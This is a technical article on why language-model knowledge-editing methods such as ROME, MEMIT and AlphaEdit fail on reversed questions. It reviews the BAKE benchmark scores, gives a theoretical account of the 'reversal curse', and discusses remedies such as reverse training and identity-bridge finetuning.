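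They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour some distance from the true one. To measure the distortion they compared the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before the edit (the matrix D) and after it (D*):

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖.

An R of zero means that no distance changed. When the false neighbour was one step from the true one, R was about 1.8, and accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on the relations that ROME was supposed to preserve. At two steps, R was about 21 and accuracy fell by 67 points. At four steps, R was 27 and accuracy fell by 75 points. Correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average, and across these corrections the drop in accuracy correlated strongly with R (r² = 0.905).

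Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern in a milder form when Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that the month eight months after January is August, July or June. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring of months deformed and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. They regard this as strong evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the loss. Ordinary edits probably cause smaller losses than those in the two-layer model, since a single ROME edit in GPT-J lowers locality by only about 4 points. The months are also unusually closely linked, so one false statement contradicts many others. But a preliminary test on countries and their cities, which form a tree, also produced shattering, so edits to facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower may cause it too.

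## What edited models answer when the question is reversed

Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, used ROME to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome and then tested the edit with other kinds of prompts, mostly on GPT-2 and sometimes on GPT-J. When the prompt asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the model gave driving directions past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". Thibodeau also swapped subject and object for many other edits, and each time the model responded as if it had not been edited.

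In one test, the model completed the Paris prompt with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." It produced the old fact when the prompt contained only Paris, then the new one after its own output had named the tower.

The Paris prompt is better evidence of inconsistency than the Rome prompt, because a model can name another landmark in Rome without contradicting the edit, but the tower can't be in both cities. Thibodeau's post gives sample outputs but no success rates, so it doesn't show how often edits fail in this way.

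Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, measured how often edited models answer reversed questions correctly. They noted that moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome gives no obvious valid reverse question, so they selected the reversible relations in zsRE by hand, which gave them 385 questions. GPT-J answered 46.4 per cent of these correctly after ROME edits, 47.7 per cent after MEMIT edits, none after MEND edits and 93.0 per cent with the in-context method IKE. They reported no score for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of ROME's 46 per cent came from the edits. Some of the questions are also doubtful. One edit changes Nebaioth's father from Ishmael to Babur, and the expected answer to "Who is the son of Babur?" is then Nebaioth, although Babur, the first Mughal emperor, had several sons.

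### How BAKE builds its reverse questions

BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing) addresses the missing baseline and, in part, the doubtful questions. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built it from facts in the Wikidata database for *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, and have since extended their tests to newer models. They sort relations into four types by how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects can share an object.

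| Relation type | Example fact | Reverse question | Form in BAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Paris is the capital of France | What is the capital of France? | Open and yes/no |
| One-to-many | Apple developed the iPhone | Which company developed the iPhone? | Open and yes/no |
| Many-to-one | *The Trial* is by Kafka | Is *The Trial* a work by Kafka? | Yes/no only |
| Many-to-many | Canada has diplomatic relations with India | Does India have diplomatic relations with Canada? | Yes/no only |

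The reverse question "Who developed the iPhone?" has one answer, Apple, but "What did Kafka write?" has many. If an edit makes Kafka the author of another book, a model that answers *The Castle* is still right, so its answer doesn't show whether the edit works in reverse. For relations like this, BAKE asks a yes/no question that names both the subject and the object. One part of the benchmark has 4,694 edits across 25 relations, each with an open and a yes/no reverse question. The other has 3,184 edits across 20 relations, with yes/no questions only.

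One edit in the BAKE benchmark makes Paris the capital of England. BAKE first checks that the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "England", and that it gives the same answer when asked which country has Paris as its political centre. A locality prompt checks that the model still places the Palace of Versailles in France. In the reverse questions, the answer to "What is the capital of England?" should change from "London" to "Paris", and the answer to "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" from "no" to "yes".

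Xu and colleagues kept an edit only if the unedited model knew the original reverse fact, in this case that London is the capital of England. They also dropped any edit if the model already accepted the reverse of the new fact. Every unedited model therefore scores zero on both forms of reverse question.

The filter also makes the test harder, because each edit has to replace an answer the model already knows. But evidence from ordinary finetuning suggests that edits would not do better without an old answer to replace. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and Llama-1 models trained on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, failed to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"

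### Forward and reverse scores

In BAKE, an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the part of BAKE that has both forms of reverse question. Xu and colleagues give no results for AlphaEdit or GRACE on Qwen 3.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, forward | Llama 3 8B, open reverse | Llama 3 8B, yes/no reverse | Qwen 3 8B, forward | Qwen 3 8B, open reverse | Qwen 3 8B, yes/no reverse |
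|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 96.41 | 0.26 | 9.37 | 95.88 | 0.31 | 11.69 |
| MEND | 84.36 | 0.52 | 7.33 | 85.91 | 0.55 | 7.92 |
| MEMIT | 97.72 | 0.19 | 28.88 | 96.95 | 0.22 | 30.55 |
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 | 98.12 | 0.26 | 35.72 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 | – | – | – |
| GRACE | 98.18 | 3.89 | 40.34 | – | – | – |
| WISE | 98.58 | 4.08 | 41.22 | 98.91 | 8.96 | 42.03 |
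| IKE (in-context) | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 | 97.66 | 48.17 | 74.21 |

After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 answers nearly every forward prompt correctly but fewer than one in a hundred open reverse questions. The newer Qwen 3 shows the same pattern. Across the six models that Xu and colleagues tested, no method that changes the original weights scored above 3.6 per cent on these reverse questions. The highest score came from ROME in GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest of the six. WISE and GRACE, which leave the original weights unchanged, did a little better, but only in-context editing got a substantial share right. On the relations that BAKE tests only with yes/no questions, Llama 3 scored 40.54 per cent with AlphaEdit and 73.98 per cent with in-context editing.

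BAKE's scores are far below those reported by Yao and colleagues. After editing with ROME, for example, GPT-J correctly answered 2.76 per cent of BAKE's open reverse questions and 46.4 per cent of Yao and colleagues' questions. The two sets of questions differ, and only BAKE excludes questions that the unedited model could already answer as the edit requires. BAKE therefore gives a better estimate of what an edit adds.

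A score near zero could still hide partial success, for example if "Paris" had become a close second to "London". To check this, Xu and colleagues compared the average log-probabilities (closer to zero means more probable) of the old and new answers to the open reverse questions in Llama 3, before and after editing. For most methods, the new answer became no more probable, and in some cases it became less probable. The exception was in-context editing, which made the new answer more probable. The old answer's probability hardly changed under any method. The typical weight edit therefore barely moves the reverse answer in the intended direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes the problem as an update fitted to one key, which the reverse question fails to activate.

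### Whether the edit entails the reverse answer

A wrong answer to a reverse question shows inconsistency only if the edited fact entails the right answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two terms of a fact does not always produce a valid inverse, and that a question the forward fact does not support may instead test whether the model makes an unjustified reversal.

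The inference holds for the Paris edit, provided that England has only one capital. Other BAKE items rest on weaker assumptions. One edit makes Scott Bradley the composer of the musical *Runaways*, and his name is the expected answer when the model is asked who composed it. But a musical can have two composers, so a model that still names the original one has not contradicted the edit. Another edit makes Norodom Sihanouk the husband of Hazel Hawke, and her name is the expected completion of "Norodom Sihanouk, who is the spouse of". But Sihanouk, a Cambodian king, married several times, so a model that names another wife has not contradicted the edit either.

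For items like these, an open question tests which name the model produces first, so its score may overstate how often the model contradicts itself. The yes/no question avoids this problem because, if Bradley composed *Runaways*, "yes" is correct whether or not he had help. Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit still doesn't answer "yes" to about 70 per cent of such questions. The log-probabilities also count against the more charitable reading, because a model that had learned that Bradley composed *Runaways* should give his name a higher probability there than it did before the edit, even if the old name remained acceptable.

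### Whether the yes/no scores measure a drift towards "yes"

The yes/no questions are also flawed, because the right answer after the edit is always "yes" and the unedited model always answers "no". An edit that made the model answer "yes" to everything would score 100 per cent. The score starts at zero, so even random disturbance to the model could only raise it.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five unedited models leaned towards "no" when asked yes/no questions in English. Rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. The study used only legal texts, and no consistent pattern appeared in German or Polish. If this lean carries over to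 BAKE, some of the initial "no" answers reflect the form of the question more than knowledge about London, and an edit that merely weakened the lean would raise the score.

If editing makes models more inclined to agree in general, they should also agree more when the question runs forwards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked edited models whether statements of their newly edited facts were true or false. One was "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", about the French actress. The right answer was always "true". After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new object for 86.0 per cent of CounterFact prompts but judged only 31.2 per cent of the corresponding statements true. With MEMIT the figures were 93.4 and 37.3 per cent. Models that had become strongly inclined to agree would have answered "true" more often.

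Those forward judgements are about as poor as BAKE's reverse ones, where AlphaEdit scored 30.24 per cent and MEMIT 28.88 in Llama 3. The failure on yes/no questions may therefore come much more from having to judge a statement than from the direction of the question. The two experiments used different models, facts and numbers of edits, so the match could be a coincidence.

A narrower kind of drift remains possible. The name Paris in "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" triggers the edit, which pushes the model towards "England". The model could then say "yes" because the two names now go together, regardless of the word "capital". This would explain why the yes/no scores are so much higher than the open ones. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) points to a similar gap in earlier research, where models that failed open reverse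 questions could succeed when the prompt listed the answer among several choices.

Liu, Xu and colleagues found signs that edits tie names together in this way. After AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 gave the new object for 95.6 per cent of CounterFact prompts, and still gave it for 73.1 per cent when the prompt ended in "is not". But on another dataset, it gave the new object for only 4.2 per cent of the "is not" prompts. The results also don't include a score for the unedited model, which might reasonably say that a French actress's mother tongue is not English.

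GRACE's result is also odd. Llama 3 edited with GRACE answered 40.34 per cent of the yes/no reverse questions as required, but only 34.88 per cent of the paraphrased forward prompts. If "yes" reflected better learning of the new fact, one would expect the paraphrases to be easier.

Questions whose correct answer is "no" would help to settle the matter. For a model edited to make Paris the capital of England, BAKE could include questions about whether the capital is Madrid, or whether Paris is England's largest port. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes such questions for forward facts. After an edit that changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the correct answer is "yes" to a question naming Pachocki and "no" to one naming Sutskever. A drift towards "yes" would raise the score on the first question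 and lower it on the second. The benchmark also has rephrased, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Only in-context editing clearly improved performance on these five kinds of question. The other methods helped slightly or did harm, so there is little sign that weight edits teach a model to tell the new version of a fact from the old.

BAKE's yes/no scores are best read as an upper limit on how often a weight edit also changes the converse in the model. The same caution applies to Xu and colleagues' test on concepts, because it uses only yes/no questions. They tested 902 edits that replace a concept's definition with a different description, and asked about the reversed statement. In Llama 3, ROME succeeded on 98.08 per cent of forward prompts and 36.58 per cent of reversed ones. RECT, which limits how much an edit changes the weights, did best, with 98.54 and 41.39 per cent. The gap therefore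 extends beyond names of people and places. In GPT-2 XL the reversed scores were lower, from 4.78 to 21.55 per cent, but some edits had also failed on forward prompts. MEMIT, for example, succeeded on only 40.82 per cent of them.

### What the success of in-context editing means

Xu and colleagues take the high scores of in-context editing as evidence that it helps the model understand the new fact deeply, but a simpler explanation is that the model can read the new statement in the prompt. If the prompt says that Paris is the capital of England, the model can find both names there and doesn't need to recall anything new from its weights. *The Reversal Curse* likewise notes that models can deduce "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Since models can often reverse a relation that they can read, their failure after a weight edit is not a general inability to reason from a fact to its converse.

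Some of the success may come from copying rather than inversion. "Paris" is prominent in the prompt, and a model could repeat it in answer to any question about England. BAKE does not test for this, because its locality prompts concern the old object (France), not the new one. One reason to suspect some copying is that, in tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-J kept its original answer to only 35.57 per cent of unrelated CounterFact prompts when the prompt also contained an in-context edit.

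In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, also failed on about half of the open reverse questions. Xu and colleagues sorted Llama 3's answers for the first 1,000 edits and found that nearly 50 per cent gave the new answer. Most of the rest gave the old one, which the model had learned in training, and some were irrelevant. For example, after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", the model answered the forward question correctly, but when the question started from the song, it named the original songwriter, Ed Cobb, just as it did after a ROME edit.

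In-context examples greatly improved the reverse answers of models already edited with ROME or MEMIT, but these models still did worse than models given only in-context editing. Xu and colleagues suggest that the weight changes impair a model's ability to use its prompt. If so, a localised edit can leave the reverse answer unchanged and make it harder to correct later with a statement in the prompt.

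## Why the reverse direction stays unchanged

ROME's own formula accounts for most of the failure. An edit to the subject with key k* changes the layer's output for any other key k by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. With the value of Λ from Meng and colleagues, this becomes

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) · s(k), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The first factor is the vector that the edit inserts, which is the same for every key. The second is the overlap between k and k*, a number weighted by C⁻¹ and scaled to equal 1 when k = k*. A key with an overlap of 0.5 therefore receives half of the inserted vector, and a key with zero overlap receives none of it.

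A reverse prompt such as "The famous tower in Rome is called the" doesn't contain the subject's name, so the key k* never occurs while the model reads the prompt. The edit can therefore affect the answer only to the extent that the other words' keys overlap with k*. This also explains why, with Thibodeau's Paris prompt, the edit took effect only after the model's own output had named the tower.

### What a prompt about Rome receives

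In the two-dimensional example, the Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), and the inserted vector is (−1, 1), which pushes away from "Paris" and towards "Rome". With the matrix C from that example, the overlap of a key (k₁, k₂) is k₁ − k₂/2. Both coordinates respond to Paris landmarks, so suppose the word "Rome" barely activates either, with a key of (0.1, 0.1). Its overlap is 0.05, and the edit moves its value from (0.2, 0) to (0.15, 0.05).

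A larger overlap between the keys for Rome and the tower would not make the edit work in reverse. Suppose the values had another coordinate, which pushes towards "Eiffel Tower". None of the stored facts uses it, so W would have a row of zeros there and the inserted vector would become (−1, 1, 0). Because the last entry is zero, the edit does not change the push towards "Eiffel Tower" for any key. Even if Rome had the same key as the tower, the layer would only push a prompt about Rome towards the word "Rome". For the layer to produce the tower's name, somebody would have to insert a second pair, with Rome's key and a value that pushes towards "Eiffel Tower".

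In a real model the inserted vector has thousands of entries, and some may favour the subject's name a little. But the search for v* optimises only for predicting the new object and keeping the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is stable, so any such effect is accidental. Later layers can also transform a small change in unpredictable ways. Xu and colleagues' measurements still fit the simple account, since most edits did not make the desired reverse answer more probable.

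MEMIT and AlphaEdit have the same limitation. For a single new fact, MEMIT's change to the output for k is the residual multiplied by

k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k / (1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*),

which is the same kind of overlap with a larger denominator. For a first AlphaEdit edit the multiplier is

k*ᵀPk / (1 + k*ᵀPk*),

where P strips out the directions that the protected keys use. Now consider the edit that makes Paris the capital of England. If the key for England is among the protected keys, Pk is close to zero, and the layer goes on returning the same value for England as before. Whatever that value contributed to the answer "London" stays in place. By the method's own standard this is a success, because a fact about England counts as an old fact about another subject, which the edit should preserve.

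### The same failure in ordinary training

Finetuning has no constraint of this kind, yet it does equally badly on BAKE's open reverse questions, partly because a gradient step on W has nearly the same form as a ROME edit. If the prompt's key is k*, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a step of size η changes W by −ηgk*ᵀ. The output for another key k then changes by −ηg(k*ᵀk), which is again a fixed vector times the overlap between the two keys. But finetuning changes every layer at once, so the algebra for one layer is not enough to predict the whole model's behavior.

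*The Reversal Curse* tested this in 2023 and gave the problem its name. Its main experiment finetuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictional celebrities, each linking a name to a description that fitted nobody else, such as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The name came first for 30 celebrities, and the description came first for another 30. Another 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Paraphrases of each statement kept its order.

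When training had put the description first, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of new prompts containing the description. When training had put the name first, it gave the right description for 50.0 per cent. This score was lower partly because the test required an exact match and descriptions are longer than names. When the prompts reversed the training order, the scores were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively.

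For the celebrities whose names had come first in training, the researchers compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training data. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less probable. Other training settings, a Llama-1 model and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents all gave the same result. So did a different task, in which Llama-1 models learned instructions for answering particular questions. The models followed more than 80 per cent of the instructions that gave the question before the answer, but fewer than 7 per cent of those that gave the answer first.

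The evidence from real facts is less direct, because nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name her son. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap. *The Reversal Curse* discusses work by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that mentioned two things in the same order as the test prompt had far more influence than examples in the opposite order.

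Training on more text does not necessarily close the gap. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to appear very often and most items rarely. Plenty of text names Tom Cruise first and then his mother, but little text names her first.

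### What next-token training leaves out

The loss for a sentence is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If A and B are single tokens, the loss for "A is B" is

−log P(A) − log P("is" | A) − log P(B | "A is").

Reducing the last term teaches the model to produce B after A, and reducing the first makes A more probable at the start of a text, whatever comes next. No term contains P(A | "B is"), the probability that a reverse question tests. Probability theory does not link the two directions either, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and a model can consistently give one a high probability and the other a low one. *The Reversal Curse* calls the gradient update "myopic" because, although it may store information about B in the model's representation of A, it does not depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

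Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved this for two small models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. The simpler model predicts one token from another with a single matrix Θ. When every token has its own coordinate, the score (logit) for token j after token i is the entry Θᵢⱼ, and the score for i after j is Θⱼᵢ. Training on the pair (i, j) changes only row i.

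Suppose the vocabulary consists of four names, including Tom and Anna, and Θ starts at zero, so every name has a probability of 0.25. One gradient step of size 1 on "Tom, Anna" adds 0.75 to the entry for Anna in Tom's row and subtracts 0.25 from the other three. The probability of Anna after Tom rises to about 0.48. Anna's row has not changed, so the probability of Tom after Anna is still 0.25.

Zhu and colleagues also analysed a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A". The training set gave both directions for some pairs and only one for the rest. As training continues, the probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of each untrained reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, even though the model sees other pairs in both directions. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and that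 each entity is a single token. It also treats the links between entities as separate numbers, so what the model learns from one pair cannot transfer to another. A 24-layer model without this restriction, trained on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in one, also predicted the missing directions no better than chance.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached a similar result without treating the links as separate. Their one-layer transformer uses a product of two matrices, as real attention layers do, so a change made for one pair can affect others. To make reversal easier, they also set the reverse relation's vector to the exact negative of the forward relation's. Gradient descent here tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) that still answers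 every training prompt by a fixed margin. When the training data contain only forward facts, that solution gives the right reverse answer the same score as every other candidate of its kind.

In the same set-up, adding statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", makes the model score the correct reverse answer above all others, even though these statements contain no information about who is married to whom. The failure therefore comes from the solution that gradient descent finds when the data don't determine the reverse direction, and is not inherent in next-token prediction or the one-layer design.

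### Objective, retrieval or representation

The proofs support the view that the training objective causes the problem. If it does, a model that has to predict A from B at some point in training should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. On a test that gave the name and asked for the description, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

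Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, ran a cleaner test with two training methods that hide some words and require the model to restore them. Both methods produced correct reverse answers, scoring 86.4 and 45.0 per cent on the invented celebrities, for example. When the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero for both methods on all three datasets where they could run this version.

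However, the objective can't be the whole explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is to the right of the gap, but in the reverse prompt "B is …", B is to the left. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that something must connect the two cases. In its one-layer model, B's support for A is a stored number, which doesn't depend on position, multiplied by the attention from the gap to B. Training with B on one side of the gap increases the stored number, which the model can then use when B is on the other side.

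A different view is that the model has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked in the reverse direction. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and added multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. Random guessing would score 25 on the multiple-choice questions.

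| Order in training | Open question, name given | Open question, description given | Multiple choice, name given | Multiple choice, description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

When the training text put names first, the model could hardly ever produce a name from its description, but it picked the right name from a list 78.3 per cent of the time. When the text put descriptions first, the model usually produced the right name in answer to an open question, but did little better than chance at choosing it from four options. Simple association between names and descriptions would not produce this difference, because they appear together equally often in both kinds of text.

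Lin and colleagues explain this by proposing that models start recalling from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70 per cent of cases for every model and type of question. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of …" can go through the listed names, recall each person's description and compare it with the question, but a model that learned the description first can't recall it from the name. One such model, asked to match a composer's description with a name, confidently attached it to the wrong person on the list. Training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of three left the scores near chance.

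So success on multiple choice shows that the model has stored the fact under the name and can use it once the name is in the prompt, but not that it has stored a link from the description back to the name. The log-probabilities in *The Reversal Curse* are evidence against such a link, since even a weak one should have made the right name more probable than a random one. Likewise, when one of BAKE's yes/no questions supplies the subject's name, a correct answer doesn't show that an edited model has stored the reverse link.

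The remaining account concerns how B is represented in the model. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that a model represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name, and in its upper layers when it is about to predict it. If the model does not connect these two representations, learning to predict "Mary Stone" as the name of Tom Smith's wife need not affect how the model processes that name when reading it. The same applies to an edit, in which "Rome" appears only as a word for the model to produce.

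To test the idea, the researchers trained transformers on artificial facts in which each entity was represented by a single learned vector instead of a name. The models saw facts about some entities in both directions and facts about others in only one, and were then tested on the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98, even with a single layer. When they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on the missing direction was 0.0 per cent.

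The first of these results is hard to reconcile with the failure of Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model, which also had one token per entity. The amount of data is one obvious difference, since Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities for the two-way facts and trained for 3 million steps. But Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-token model from scratch on nearly 40,000 short sequences that mostly covered both directions, and it still scored close to zero. It is unclear which features of the training let a model learn reversal in this abstract setting.

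Wang and Sun add that similar names interfere with each other during learning. They argue that, because of the overlap term in the gradient step above, an update meant for one person also changes the representation of another person whose name produces overlapping activations. In their design for linking an entity's two roles, accuracy fell as more entities shared a first name or surname. In the deeper versions, it was near zero once 20 entities shared each first name and each surname.

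Models do not seem to need a unified representation to give correct reverse answers, though. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the models that could reverse facts and found that the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With one training method, a linear classifier could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The models appeared to have stored two separate entries, although a linear test could have missed a more complicated connection between them.

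The three accounts are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for the first. In current language models, training on one direction creates a link from A to B that the model can use only when A is in the text. If the model represents B differently when reading it than when predicting it, that would explain why the training has so little effect on the other direction.

### Why the same model can reverse a fact in its prompt

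If the prompt contains the sentence "A is B", attention at B's position can collect information about A, which came earlier. When B appears again in the question, attention can find the earlier B and retrieve A. The same procedure works for any pair of names, so the weights need to contain only the procedure, not the fact.

Ordinary training gives the model practice at reversing facts. *The Reversal Curse* notes that both orders often appear in one document, as when an article introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space and later begins a sentence with "As the first woman in space". The next-token loss then includes the probability of her name given the description, but the model can get the name from the earlier sentence. Such documents probably teach it to reverse facts in its context much more than facts it has to recall.

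Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt. They then compared the probabilities it gave to a correct answer and several wrong ones. With the whole celebrity dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right on the reversed questions. After finetuning, it was nearly always wrong, which is worse than guessing. It gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description in the question.

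The advantage of the prompt was smaller for statements about nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Here the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that strange words make a long prompt harder to use. They tested only one model, but other researchers had already documented each half of the contrast in several models.

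Finetuning worked better on reversed relations when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, replaced the words with invented ones, and described it in 2,200 short articles. After finetuning on these, the model did better than chance on reversed relations, but worse than when the articles were in its prompt. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has another way to infer that eagles are birds. A localised edit doesn't add supporting facts like these.

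Models have to learn how to reverse a fact given in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested small GPT-2-type models on statements such as "The son of Michael is John". When the question ran in the opposite direction, the models tended to rank a wrong name above the right one. Mistral, a larger model, largely avoided this error. But size is not the only factor, because in *The Reversal Curse* even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters reversed at least 96 per cent of the statements in its prompt after seeing three worked examples.

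The near-perfect scores on the invented celebrities are well above those of in-context editing on BAKE. The model had no prior information about the celebrities to conflict with the statement in the prompt, whereas a BAKE edit has to override an answer the model has already learned.

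## Training and editing methods that work in both directions

The direct remedy is to make a second edit for the converse, so that a model edited to make Paris the capital of England also answers "Paris" when asked for England's capital. Adding a single converse takes little work, but an edit has many other consequences, and someone has to write out each one.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives examples from RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling. It should name the new person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, or when a question uses another of Prince's names. A complete list of these consequences would have to include every description that fits Prince and every fact about the new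 sibling. Covering them all would also take many more edits, each of which can damage the model.

An editor can instead include the reverse of the fact in the objective of a single edit. BIRD does this for ordinary next-word models, but it has almost no effect on open reverse questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* collects published scores on BAKE with GPT-J, where BIRD scores 2.9 per cent and ROME scores 2.8.

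### Reversed training text

A program can produce the second statement automatically if it doesn't have to be good English. Golovneva and colleagues reversed the word order of training documents, kept names intact, and trained models on both the original and reversed text. A reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise". The model still reads from left to right, but it has to predict Cruise after reading his mother's name. They compare the reversed text to a second language, because the model has to transfer what it learns there to normal English.

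The first test of training on reversed text used random pairs of invented names. The training data contained every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test covered the other half in reverse. Ordinary training gave zero accuracy. Reversing the order of all words, including those within names, gave 95.8 per cent for two-word names but only 2.0 per cent for five-word names, probably because the model had learned to produce the names backwards. Reversing the text but keeping each name intact gave 100 per cent at every name length.

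In a test on invented biographies, a model trained on reversed text with names kept intact recalled a person's full name 99.0 per cent of the time when given all six details about them, compared with zero after ordinary training. When given only the birth date, it scored zero. A reversed biography puts the name after all the other details, so the model learns to predict the name from those details together. This limitation matters for editing because most reverse questions about an edited fact supply just one detail.

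Reverse training produced small gains on questions about real people. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to name a celebrity, given a parent. Accuracy was 0.9 per cent for a standard model and 3.6 per cent for the best reverse-trained one. With ten attempts, these figures rose to 3.9 and 10.4 per cent. Reversal doubles the number of training tokens, but the standard model in this comparison had the same computing budget.

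### The Identity Bridge recipe

Ma and colleagues tried to get the same effect without reversed facts. Their Identity Bridge adds statements that map each entity to itself, which is enough for a one-layer transformer to infer the reverse of the facts it has learned. They tested the idea on a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by randomly pairing names into 100 married couples and finetuning the model on three kinds of question.

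| Training question | Answer | Copies in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

The model was then asked questions such as who Bob's wife is, and it answered about half of them correctly. A similar method for parents and children did about as well. Training on the forward facts alone gave zero accuracy.

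The recipe is fragile, however. Training on the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice", which works in the one-layer proof, taught Llama nothing about the reverse direction. Even the working version lets the model take a shortcut, because the second question contains its own answer. Within a few training steps the model was copying the name from the question almost every time, so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The copying fell to about 10 per cent of test questions by step 200 and then slowly rose again.

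Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close to 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers, and 10 per cent for three-token names. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. It was 12 per cent at a weight decay of 0.15, 55 per cent at 0.30 and 33 per cent at 0.45.

Ma and colleagues say the added statements contain no new information, which is logically true. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to produce Alice's name as the answer to a question about a wife, which the forward facts never do. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn the converse from forward statements alone.

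### Predicting missing words from both sides

A masked language model learns by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides. If training hides "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of England", the model has to recover it from "England", which is close to what a reverse question requires. A masked diffusion model generates text in the same way, starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps.

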